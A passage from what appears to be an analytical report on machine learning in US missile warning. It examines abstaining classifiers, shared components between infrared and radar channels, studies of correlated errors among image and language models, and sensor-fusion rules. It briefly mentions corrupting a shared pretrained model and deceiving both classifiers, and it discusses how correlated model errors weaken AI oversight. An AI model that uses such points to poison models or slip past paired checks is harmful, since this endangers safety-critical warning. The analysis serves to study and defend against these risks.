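A classifier can also be confidently wrong, a danger that the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) stresses for neural networks. When this happens, the classifier does not abstain, so the fallback never receives the event.

In the example of imperfect sorting, the classifier abstains on 80 per cent of the hard events and answers the other 20 per cent. If one in ten of those answers wrongly reports an attack, they cause one false alarm in every 5,000 events. The fallback adds about one false confirmation in every 12,500 events. A better fallback would reduce these false confirmations but not the more frequent false alarms from the classifier's own answers.

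If officers still require radar confirmation for every infrared report, radar can contradict a mistaken verdict of "missile". A mistaken "not a missile" is harder to correct. If the classifier confidently discards the event, NORAD has no infrared report to support the radar detection that follows minutes later. Officers would then have good reason to suspect a radar error, because in the table's example an unsupported radar report has at most a 4.5 per cent chance of indicating a real attack.

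### A standing check used as a spare

A Simplex backup normally takes control only after the system switches to it, whereas dual phenomenology is the standing check for strategic warning. Space Operations Command's directive makes no exception for signals that are easy to interpret.

If every event must still be confirmed by both radar and infrared, an abstention changes little. Officers would wait for radar whether the classifier abstained or confidently reported a missile, so the cross-check would not be a fallback in any new sense. The abstention could still give them early notice that the infrared evidence is weak.

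If the cross-check is used only when the classifier abstains, the system loses much of its protection on easy events. The crews would also get less practice. Hayes estimates that they see 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, so they regularly judge ordinary launches. If a classifier decided 95 per cent of these, a crew would judge one or fewer per shift. Crews would mostly see strange events, with few ordinary ones for comparison, and would judge them under the greatest time pressure. Their skills would probably decline, although public sources describe the crews' workload and not how well they perform.

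The arrangement also makes it easy to count one safeguard twice. If a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 events and a cross-check fails once in 9,900, it is a mistake to multiply the two rates and claim one false alarm in about 10 million. A cross-check that receives only declined events offers no protection on the events the classifier answers, and the rate in this example is about 1 in 920. If the cross-check applies to every event, the 1 in 9,900 already includes the classifier's errors, because the classifier is part of the infrared channel. The system has only two checks, infrared and radar, and the multiplication counts infrared twice.

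In a simulation by Terrosi and his co-authors, applying the monitor's earlier success rate to the improved network underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent. They call this kind of shortcut "illusory" and conclude that engineers must test the learned component and its safeguard together after every change. In missile warning, retraining the classifier would change which events it declines, so a reliability figure for the fallback would apply only to the classifier version it was measured with.

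## Where is machine learning entering missile warning, and what could the two sensors share?

The abstaining classifier in these calculations is hypothetical, but machine learning is already entering missile-warning systems. Public documents describe a learned filter for infrared tracks, learned software that classifies objects detected by the early-warning radars, and plans to combine infrared and radar data.

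Much of this machine learning work serves theatre warning, the quicker service for forces in the field, or missile defence, which guides interceptors towards incoming warheads. Both missions share many satellites and radars with strategic warning, so a component built for either mission can end up in both the radar and infrared sides of the cross-check.

### A filter for false infrared tracks

The clearest infrared example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, chose the project as the first winner of an internal competition and gave it $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. In late 2023, Sodders reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with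 about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event.

An 80 per cent cut would still leave 240 false tracks for every real one. The perfect record on real events is also limited evidence of a low miss rate. If the trial had the same mix as the monthly traffic, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real events. With no misses in 83 events, we could say with 99 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5.4 per cent. That limit would be lower if the developers had added real launches, but Sodders does not give the mix. The monthly figures also imply only five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes estimates that crews see at least that many missiles in a single quiet shift. The two counts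 presumably use different definitions of an event.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software judges false. Sodders describes operators receiving fewer false events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful track but still present it to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides the track, nobody reviews its verdict of "not a missile," and no fallback can catch a mistake. If it only flags the track, the operator can correct a mistake, although someone who has seen hundreds of correct flags may not look hard at the next one. Neither version abstains, because even a flag gives the operator a provisional verdict.

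Northrop Grumman expected to deliver the software in early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that operational use at the SBIRS ground stations would start that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced that operational use began, so the software's status at the end of 2026 is unclear.

The Space Force also runs a laboratory for infrared data, the Overhead Persistent Infrared Tools, Applications and Processing Lab. NSTXL (2024), which manages a contracting consortium for military space projects, listed as "under evaluation" a laboratory project that would use AI to detect, track and characterise infrared events. Mönch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* covers an older contract with Decisive Analytics for machine-learning software that would detect targets and identify their type in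 real time. Both are development projects, and neither account describes operational use.

### New ground software for the satellites

The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes infrared data. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the second delivery of the new system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), on 23 September 2025 (Space Operations Command, 2025). This delivery added data-processing software to hardware that the squadron had accepted in April 2024. According to Space Systems Command, SciTec developed the processing software, and Raytheon helped to develop the framework that runs it. Neither announcement mentions machine learning. *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026) reported in October 2026 that SciTec had added data from geosynchronous infrared satellites.

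FORGE is so far in service at a centre that supplies technical intelligence and a picture of regional conflicts. Sodders reported in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that by early 2027 FORGE would also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which performs the round-the-clock national warning mission.

The Space Force plans to bring data from ground sensors, including the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, into FORGE alongside satellite data. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior manager of the project, gave the example of correlating a hit from SBIRS with information from a ground radar. Medeiros said that much of the older data sat in separate systems, whereas FORGE would process all of it centrally. Separate systems helped in 1979 and 1980, when officers used direct sensor feeds to establish that displays from NORAD's computers were false. Central processing would remove this protection only if the Space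 Force also closed the direct feeds.

### Machine learning on the warning radars

The Missile Defense Agency has already fielded radar software that uses machine learning. The software, called Advanced Object Classification, helps the Upgraded Early Warning Radars tell objects apart while a missile's warheads coast through space. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reported in October 2025 that the software has 37 algorithms and that the agency was seeking companies to improve the first version. The agency wants the next version to have a classification database that staff can change without recompiling the software.

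This software serves missile defence, where the main difficulty is choosing which object to intercept. Strategic warning has to establish whether an attack is coming at all, and a decoy is almost as good evidence of that as a warhead on the same path. But the same radars do both jobs at once, according to *Upgraded Early Warning Radar* by RTX, their manufacturer. Public sources do not show whether the learned classification affects the warning report. The agency required no change to the radar's hardware, waveforms or pulse scheduling, so the software probably works on echoes the radar already collects for warning.

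There seems to be no publicly known radar equivalent of the SBIRS filter for strategic warning. The closest project, which Inknowvation lists as a research award of about $1.5 million, would use machine learning to reduce the effect of harmless objects and signals on missile-defence radars.

Meanwhile, the Space Force is rebuilding the radars. Its solicitation, listed on HigherGov as *Ground Based Radar Digitization (GBRD)* (2026), covers the five upgraded radars and the older one at Cavalier. A "near-common automation platform" would replace their differing operating systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* counts eight radars in the wider project, with the last four due to enter the fielding phase in fiscal 2030. *USSF Awards $423M Radar Contracts to Raytheon, 2 Others* (Jamison, July 2026) names the winners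 as Raytheon, SciTec and WildStar. Their work includes expanding the radars' ability to classify objects. Two of the three also worked on FORGE.

### Pressure to combine the data

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to combine many kinds of evidence. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), lists radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports among the inputs. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data and issue alerts with confidence scores that analysts or automated systems can use.

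With a confidence score, a designer would only have to set a threshold to add abstention, but the request does not ask for software that can decline to answer. The request describes what the Pentagon wants, not a system in service, and proposals are due on 24 September. It refers broadly to space and missile threats, but *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile-defence project.

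Much of the pressure for speed comes from missile defence. *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (SpaceNews, 2026) reports on a March 2026 conference at which Paul Wloszek of L3Harris called for radar and infrared data to produce an answer in seconds. He said new satellites use onboard processing to identify hypersonic weapons, whereas older systems rely on people to judge whether a heat signature is a threat. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that human review could work at that speed. Warning officers have minutes to assess an intercontinental missile, so speed is a weaker reason to automate their judgement. They could still end up with the faster design if warning and defence used the same processing.

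NORAD already uses Pathfinder, a system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). But they write that early-warning systems rely on rule-based programs to identify launches and trajectories, and that human operators validate the results. If so, machine learning had not replaced the core of missile detection by September 2025.

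### What law and policy require

Official policy on AI in nuclear command focuses on human control. Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025, quoted by Hays, states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's order.

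Strategic Command wants to use AI more widely within those limits. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that machine learning would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI.

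Cotton's word "informing" arguably extends his promise to missile warning, but people can supervise both sensor chains without knowing that the chains share a fault. Neither Cotton's statement nor the quoted part of section 1638 requires infrared and radar to use separate models, training data or software.

### Which parts could both channels share?

Some shared parts appear in public records, while others are only possibilities. In the table, "documented" means a public source describes the sharing or a plan for it, "plausible" means known components or ordinary engineering practice make it likely, and "hypothetical" means there is no sign of it in public sources.

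| Shared part | Public evidence | Sharing between channels |
|---|---|---|
| Threat simulators and signature libraries | Developers simulate infrared data, and the radar software will have an editable database | Plausible |
| Labels from the other sensor | Operational logs informed the SBIRS filter | Plausible |
| Pretrained model | None for warning classifiers | Hypothetical |
| Correlation layer | FORGE's managers plan to match satellite and radar data | Documented plan |
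| Software libraries and chips | FORGE uses commercial and open-source software | Plausible |
| Contractor | Raytheon and SciTec work on both channels | Documented |
| Simultaneous updates | None | Hypothetical |
| Operating unit | Mission Delta 4 runs satellites and radars | Documented |

### Threat models and borrowed labels

Developers of a warning classifier have no recordings of a real attack on North America, and secrecy limits their access to other data. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps* reports that the military's launch alerts are too highly classified to give to programmers at start-ups. Simulation is one way around this, and Polliard and Kelley describe a tool from the Air Force Institute of Technology that imitates the data infrared satellites send down.

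A radar simulator would calculate echoes instead of heat, but both simulators need a description of the same enemy missile, including how long it burns and how many objects it releases. If intelligence analysts think a new missile burns for four minutes when it burns for three, the infrared simulator would produce a plume that lasts too long and, assuming the same thrust, the radar simulator would produce warheads that travel too fast. The real missile could then look unfamiliar to both classifiers, which would make a missed confirmation more likely.

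Leaving something out of the simulators can have the opposite effect. If they include many missiles but no example of a new civilian rocket, both classifiers may label the rocket a missile because that is the closest category in their training data. Libraries of known signatures carry the same risk. Stengel said that engineers would add new foreign weapons to the infrared filter's training scenarios, and the Missile Defense Agency wants to update its radar database quickly. If one intelligence office supplied both updates, a single wrong entry would reach both channels.

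Training labels can also carry errors from one sensor to the other. Engineers training a radar classifier need to know which archived tracks were missiles, and the infrared channel's reports are a convenient source of labels. Suppose infrared crews had mistaken a random 10 per cent of falling rocket stages for missiles. A well-trained radar classifier would then give the track of a falling stage a missile probability of about 0.1, so random mistakes would do limited harm.

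Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If the crews had mislabelled 90 per cent of the stages that fell at a shallow angle, the radar classifier could measure the angle and learn to give those tracks a probability of about 0.9. Both channels would probably misidentify the next such stage. A test that used the same labels would hide the problem, because it would count the radar classifier's copy of the infrared error as correct.

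Space Systems Command planned to use operational logs to inform the SBIRS infrared filter. If those logs record officers' final assessments, which can draw on both kinds of sensor, the filter may already be learning partly from radar. Public accounts do not describe how the logs label each event.

### A common model and common code

Engineers can save time and data by adapting a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset. If both warning channels started from the same model, they could inherit the same blind spots. Both channels eventually turn their signals into tracks, which are sequences of positions over time, so one pretrained model of moving objects could serve both, even if an image model were of little use for raw radar echoes. An attacker who corrupted that shared model before either team adopted it would compromise both channels.

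Language models could also lead to shared faults, though less directly. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes using them to look for timing faults in a missile interceptor's software. Programmers on both warning channels could plausibly use the same assistant, and a type of bug it tends to overlook could then survive in both.

Ordinary software libraries create a similar link without any machine learning. FORGE's framework uses commercial, government and open-source software, and the new radar platform will probably use some of the same packages for clocks, coordinates or arithmetic. An error in converting coordinates could shift the satellite's launch point and the radar's track in the same direction, so the two would match but be wrong. A bug that crashes a shared package could stop both systems from reporting. A flaw in a common processor chip could have either effect. These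 faults are less likely to make both systems report the same false attack, because they would have to create a believable missile in two different kinds of data.

The common radar platform also creates a risk within the radar channel. Today, a fault in one operating system may not affect the sites that use another. Once all the sites run nearly the same software, one fault could affect them all, so a second radar would be a weaker check on the first.

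### Matching a plume to a track

A correlation layer has to decide which radar track belongs to which plume. This is difficult because the radars also track satellites and debris. If the software pairs a false infrared report with a satellite that happens to pass at the right moment, officers will appear to have two confirmations of an attack, even though the radar correctly tracked a real object.

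Suppose an unrelated object falls within the software's matching limits in 1 of every 100 false infrared reports. Those matches alone would give false support ten times as often as independent radar errors would at the rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier. Tighter limits would reduce the coincidences but could reject a real missile on an unexpected path. A learned matcher might choose better limits, but the radar's apparent support would then depend on one more trained component. The software layer could also corrupt both reports after the sensors sent them, as NORAD's message computer did in 1980.

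### The same companies and the same command

SciTec has a $93.7 million agreement for a common architecture for upgrading the radars, according to LeoLabs (2026), a radar company working with it. SciTec also wrote FORGE's processing software, so its engineers could reuse code, test data or assumptions from one project in the other. They may not, since separate teams often work under separate contracts. But the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment produced linked failures without talking to each other, and colleagues in one company have many more ways to pass on a mistake.

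The first big changes to the two channels will probably not coincide. FORGE should reach the strategic warning squadron by early 2027, while the solicitation sets an October 2029 deadline for the radar prototypes. After that, the plans for both projects include frequent software releases. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, FORGE's manager, said that "by design we should never be done". If both channels received a new version of the same library or threat file in the same week, a fault could enter both before either had run long enough to reveal it.

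The two channels also share a command. Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit based at Buckley, operates the infrared satellites and the ground radars for both strategic and theatre warning. The main exception is one upgraded radar, which the Royal Air Force operates, according to Buckley Space Force Base. A single command can give crews on both channels the same training and instructions. If it told them all to treat a classifier's abstention as "no event", they could miss the same attack even if the two classifiers had nothing in common. Its commander would also have the authority to find out which parts the two channels share.

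## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Most pairs of separately trained models that researchers have tested erred together more often than chance would predict. Using different sensors weakened the link but did not remove it. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers and language models that receive identical inputs, and much less often on models that use different sensors. The parts that the two warning channels could share therefore matter more than they would if learned models made unrelated mistakes.

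### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate classifiers agree on most cases because both are usually right, so their raw agreement rate is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with that expected from two independent classifiers of the same accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the errors of image classifiers and called the result error consistency.

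Suppose two classifiers judge the same 1,000 events and each gets 900 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

They are both right or both wrong in 920 events, so the observed agreement is 0.92. Independent classifiers would both be right in 0.9 × 0.9 of the events and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, which gives an expected agreement of 0.82. Then:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

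A kappa of 0 means that the classifiers err together only as often as they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always err on the same events. In this example, both are wrong on 60 events, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

If two classifiers have the same error rate, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, which many studies report instead. With r for that correlation and p for the error rate:

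probability that both err = r × p × (1 − p) + p²

When errors are rare, this is almost the same as the beta-factor formula with r in place of b, so a measured correlation can serve as a rough estimate of b.

Both measures usually count false alarms and misses together, so a high kappa could come mostly from correlated misses, which do little harm to the two-sensor test.

### Networks that receive the same pictures

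The early evidence comes from image recognition. Geirhos and his co-authors compared 16 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs with human volunteers. On 160 pictures that resembled line drawings, the most similar pair of networks had a kappa of 0.79, although they came from different design families and one had 18 layers while the other had 121. On pictures that gave one object the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a standard network and a person.

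These networks are old and the pictures were deliberately odd, but the result suggests that after a classifier abstains, a crew looking at the same infrared data may be a more independent check than a second network.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image models, mostly of similar accuracy, with one standard network to find which differences in training make two models' mistakes differ most. Restarting the training from new random numbers changed the mistakes least. Changing the training settings, the architecture, the training objective and the dataset had progressively larger effects. The standard network was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and a model trained on different data for a different objective was right 75.5 per cent of the time. Combined, the two were right 83.4 per cent of the time.

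Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, 2021) measured how training on separate data affects the correlation between the errors of two small networks. When both networks learned from the same examples, their errors correlated at 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on small photographs. When each learned from its own half of the examples, the correlations fell to 0.58 and about 0.65. Changing the architecture made almost no difference.

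Hiring two contractors to build different networks would therefore give little protection against shared mistakes if both used the same training data. Splitting one dataset in two helps more, but most of the correlation remains, presumably because both halves contain the same kinds of examples and have the same gaps. Gottschalk and his co-authors also tried penalising shared mistakes during training. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 on the letters, but accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent.

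### Language models from rival companies

Language models offer a larger test, because many companies have built them separately and tested them on the same public questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. For 71 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

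On the first set, sharing a developer was associated with 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with 8 points more. Accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Supplier names alone may therefore not show whether two models have a common origin.

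These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they don't estimate b. Pairs of warning classifiers with only two possible verdicts would score 100 per cent by definition. The study's findings about the causes of agreement are more useful.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that uses kappa's formula but calculates agreement from the probabilities each model assigns to the answers. If one model gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. Unlike kappa on errors, the measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. With two categories and only the top answers counted, it reduces to error consistency.

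Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. If warning classifiers followed the same pattern, upgrading both the radar and infrared classifiers could reduce false confirmations less than expected. For example, if each channel's error rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 while the correlation between their errors rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the rate of false confirmations would stay at about 1 in 10,000.

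Studies from 2026 measure joint errors more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

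9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Kohli also checked whether this shortfall arose because the models found the same items hard. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the 100 people, explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on this task. Engineers who looked for risky events by asking officers which ones were hard to judge could therefore miss many of the errors that two models share.

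More capable models still tended to make mistakes on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, a task with two possible verdicts. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and joint errors were 7.7 times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent.

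Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. At the study's average error rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, roughly the same as two leading models. A weaker model can therefore prevent joint errors as well as a stronger one if its mistakes are less similar to those of the model it is paired with. In missile warning, the weaker model would also miss more real attacks, and the two-sensor test would fail more often.

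Running the same model twice gives even less protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

 The correlation in that 2026 paper ranged from 0.59 for copies of a Llama model to 0.83 for copies of a Mistral model.

Programs written by language models also share faults, much like the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that used twelve models to solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. If engineers on both warning channels used language models to write ordinary software, choosing different models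 would give only partial protection against shared faults.

### Different sensors, same scene

Self-driving cars are the closest public comparison to missile warning, because they often combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An influential safety proposal, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), assumed that such sensors err almost independently. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog and rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argued that they may make a camera miss a real object and lidar register one that isn't there. The sensors would then disagree, so the shared cause would not produce a false confirmation.

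The proposal assumed an answer to this question, and data from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) can test part of that assumption. The researchers ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent and the lidar detector missed 39.8 per cent. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed about 21 per cent of the same objects, but both missed 31.2 per cent. The expected rates and kappas in this table are calculated from the published counts.

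| Distance from the car | Both detectors miss | Expected if independent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.28 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.33 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.48 |
| All objects | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.39 |

Distant objects are harder for both detectors because they cover fewer camera pixels and return fewer laser pulses. Mixing easy nearby objects with hard distant ones accounts for part of the overall correlation between the detectors' misses, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. But within each distance band, the detectors still missed the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the correlation was strongest in the worst conditions.

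The sensors' different physics did provide some protection, because the two detectors' weaknesses overlapped only partly. Of all traffic cones, 16.8 per cent were found by the camera but missed by the laser detector, compared with only 2.9 per cent of trucks, because small objects return few laser pulses.

This experiment measured misses but not false alarms, so it doesn't directly estimate how often two sensors would confirm something that isn't there. It also left out weather and lighting. The exact percentages depend on the detectors, and both detectors were much less accurate than a warning system would need to be.

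*When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026) used separate detectors on visible and thermal video from an aerial survey of red deer. The detectors produced 94 tracks. Requiring both to agree left 30, all of which belonged to real animals. This supports the two-sensor rule, but with only 30 tracks, the false-confirmation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

Gottschalk and his co-authors imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digits from different angles. The average error correlation was about 0.24, far below the 0.58 for networks trained on separate letters but given the same pictures as input. Viewing one object from different angles is more like using the two infrared satellites in Strategic Command's "stereo" standard than using a satellite and a radar, and the researchers caution that their results do not directly apply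 to physically different sensors.

Faults in equipment and software can also remove the benefit of using sensors that work on different physical principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) concludes that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently under a single environmental problem, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while radar keeps working. That assumption can fail when software freezes or delays data before they are combined. A calibration error can also shift measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

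There is much less evidence on what shared labels do. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) describes a set of 10,228 paired visible and thermal images in which annotators labelled only the thermal ones. They could not label objects that were invisible in the thermal images, so a visible-light model trained on the labels would learn to ignore those objects. The paper shows how one sensor's limits can affect a model trained on another sensor's images, but it does not measure the effect on joint errors. The camera and lidar experiment doesn't isolate this effect either, because it did not compare shared labels with separate ones.

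### Do models abstain on the same cases?

If the same events are hard for two classifiers to classify, both may abstain on them. Research on abstention usually concerns one model at a time, as in *Know When to Abstain* (2025). None of the studies discussed here counted how often two models abstained on the same input.

The closest evidence comes from Gottschalk and his co-authors, who sorted their test pictures into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. In the most uncertain group, where a classifier would be most likely to abstain, the errors of the most differently trained pair had a correlation of 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs.

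A correlation of that size would weaken the fallback considerably. In the earlier example, independent errors produced a false confirmation in 1 of every 100 hard events. With a correlation of 0.25, the rate would be about 1 in every 31.

At the other extreme, where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. Errors there must have been rare, and some may have been labelling mistakes, since two networks that correctly recognised a mislabelled picture would both be marked wrong. Even so, the pattern suggests that abstaining on uncertain cases may remove many of the errors that two models do not share but leave the confident errors that they do share.

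If abstentions also had a correlation of 0.25, both classifiers would abstain on about 1 in 70 events, up from the earlier figure of 1 in 400 for independent abstentions. The 0.25 figure is for errors, and the true correlation between abstentions could be higher or lower.

Passing uncertain cases to a second model may not help much, even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one type to the other brought only small gains. But both types read the same text, whereas radar would add new evidence to a case on which an infrared classifier had abstained.

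### What carries over to missile warning

None of these studies tested radar and infrared missile-warning models together. The next table shows how much protection would remain if the warning channels' errors were about as correlated as those in the studies. It assumes, as before, that each channel gives a false report in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | False confirmations |
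|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same training data (letters) | 0.71 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Same inputs, separate training data (letters) | 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Camera and lidar, misses only | 0.39 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Different views of the same digits | about 0.24 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

All the measured correlations are well above the b of 0.1 used in earlier examples. But the models in these experiments were wrong in roughly 10 to 50 per cent of cases, and a correlation measured on common errors may not hold for errors a hundred times rarer. Knight and Leveson's programs failed much less often, and their results corresponded to a b of about 0.02.

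Radar and infrared warning sensors also differ more than a camera and lidar on the same car do. The car's sensors observe the same object at the same moment from almost the same place, so distance and obstructions affect both. A warning satellite and a radar observe different parts of a missile's flight from very different places, which is a strong reason to expect their sensor errors to be less correlated than the car's.

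Using different sensors is a weaker reason to expect independence in the processing. In the image experiments, training data had more influence than architecture on which mistakes two networks shared. If both warning classifiers learned from simulations of the same enemy missiles, or if one learned from the other's labels, they could share some mistakes despite the different sensors. A common pretrained model could have the same effect, though there is little direct evidence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, warns that running several models on hard inputs gives "false security" without independent data. It leaves the effect of shared pretrained components to future work.

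All of these figures measure mistakes made when no one is trying to deceive the sensors. An enemy who wanted to deceive both would look for events that both classifiers misjudge, so an average correlation could greatly understate the danger.

Engineers could measure the correlation for an actual pair of warning classifiers, but showing a lower correlation takes more testing. By Gottschalk and his co-authors' formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 0.001 would take about 2.7 million events judged by both channels, even if the true correlation were zero. With the error rates used here, ruling out a correlation of 0.1 would take about 30,000 events with no attack and no false confirmation. Only simulation, with the limits already described, could supply that many.

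## Does combining infrared and radar data in one model remove the cross-check?

Combining infrared and radar data removes the cross-check if officers receive only the combined result, because strong evidence from one sensor can then outweigh contrary evidence from the other. The cross-check remains if each sensor's data still produces a separate result and an attack counts as confirmed only when both results indicate one. The Space Force's plan to process satellite and radar data in one ground system is compatible with either arrangement.

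### Three ways to combine two sensors

Engineers can feed the satellite's raw heat signals and the radar's raw echoes into one model. They can instead score each channel's data separately for how strongly they indicate an attack, then add the scores. Or they can test each channel's data separately and declare an attack only if both tests are positive.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) describes these options as different amounts of compression. A sensor can send a fusion centre all its raw data, a summary such as a likelihood, or a single yes-or-no bit. Designers usually compress because bandwidth or battery power is short. Designers of missile-warning systems have another reason to compress, because a single bit limits how much one channel can influence the result.

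Neural network researchers use different names. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw inputs or simple features, from mid-level fusion, which merges features the network has extracted separately from each sensor's data. Late fusion keeps the sensors' data separate until near the output. A late-fusion network still usually produces one combined answer, so the term does not imply that both sensors must agree.

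### A merged score against an agreement rule

To add scores from different sensors, engineers need a common unit. The usual one is the log-likelihood ratio:

score = ln(probability of the data if there is an attack / probability of the data if there is not)

A positive score is evidence for an attack, a negative score is evidence against one, and zero is neutral. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the model can add their scores.

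Suppose the infrared data score +6, the radar data score −2, and the system declares an attack at +3 or above. These scores mean that the infrared data are about 400 times as probable in an attack as otherwise, while the radar data are about 7 times as probable without one. The merged score is +4, so the system declares an attack even though the radar data are evidence against one. If each channel had to reach +3 by itself, radar would not confirm an attack.

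| Infrared score | Radar score | Merged score | Merged rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −2 | +4 | Attack | No confirmation |
| +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 | Attack | No confirmation |
| +4 | −3 | +1 | No attack | No confirmation |
| +6 | +4 | +10 | Attack | Attack |

A radar score of −2 is what a radar that detects about 86 per cent of real missiles would contribute by finding nothing.

Whether +3 is a sensible threshold depends on how rare attacks are and how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 declined events is an attack, as assumed earlier, a merged score of +4 means the probability of an attack is about 5 per cent. At that base rate, declaring an attack at +3 makes sense only if missing an attack is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

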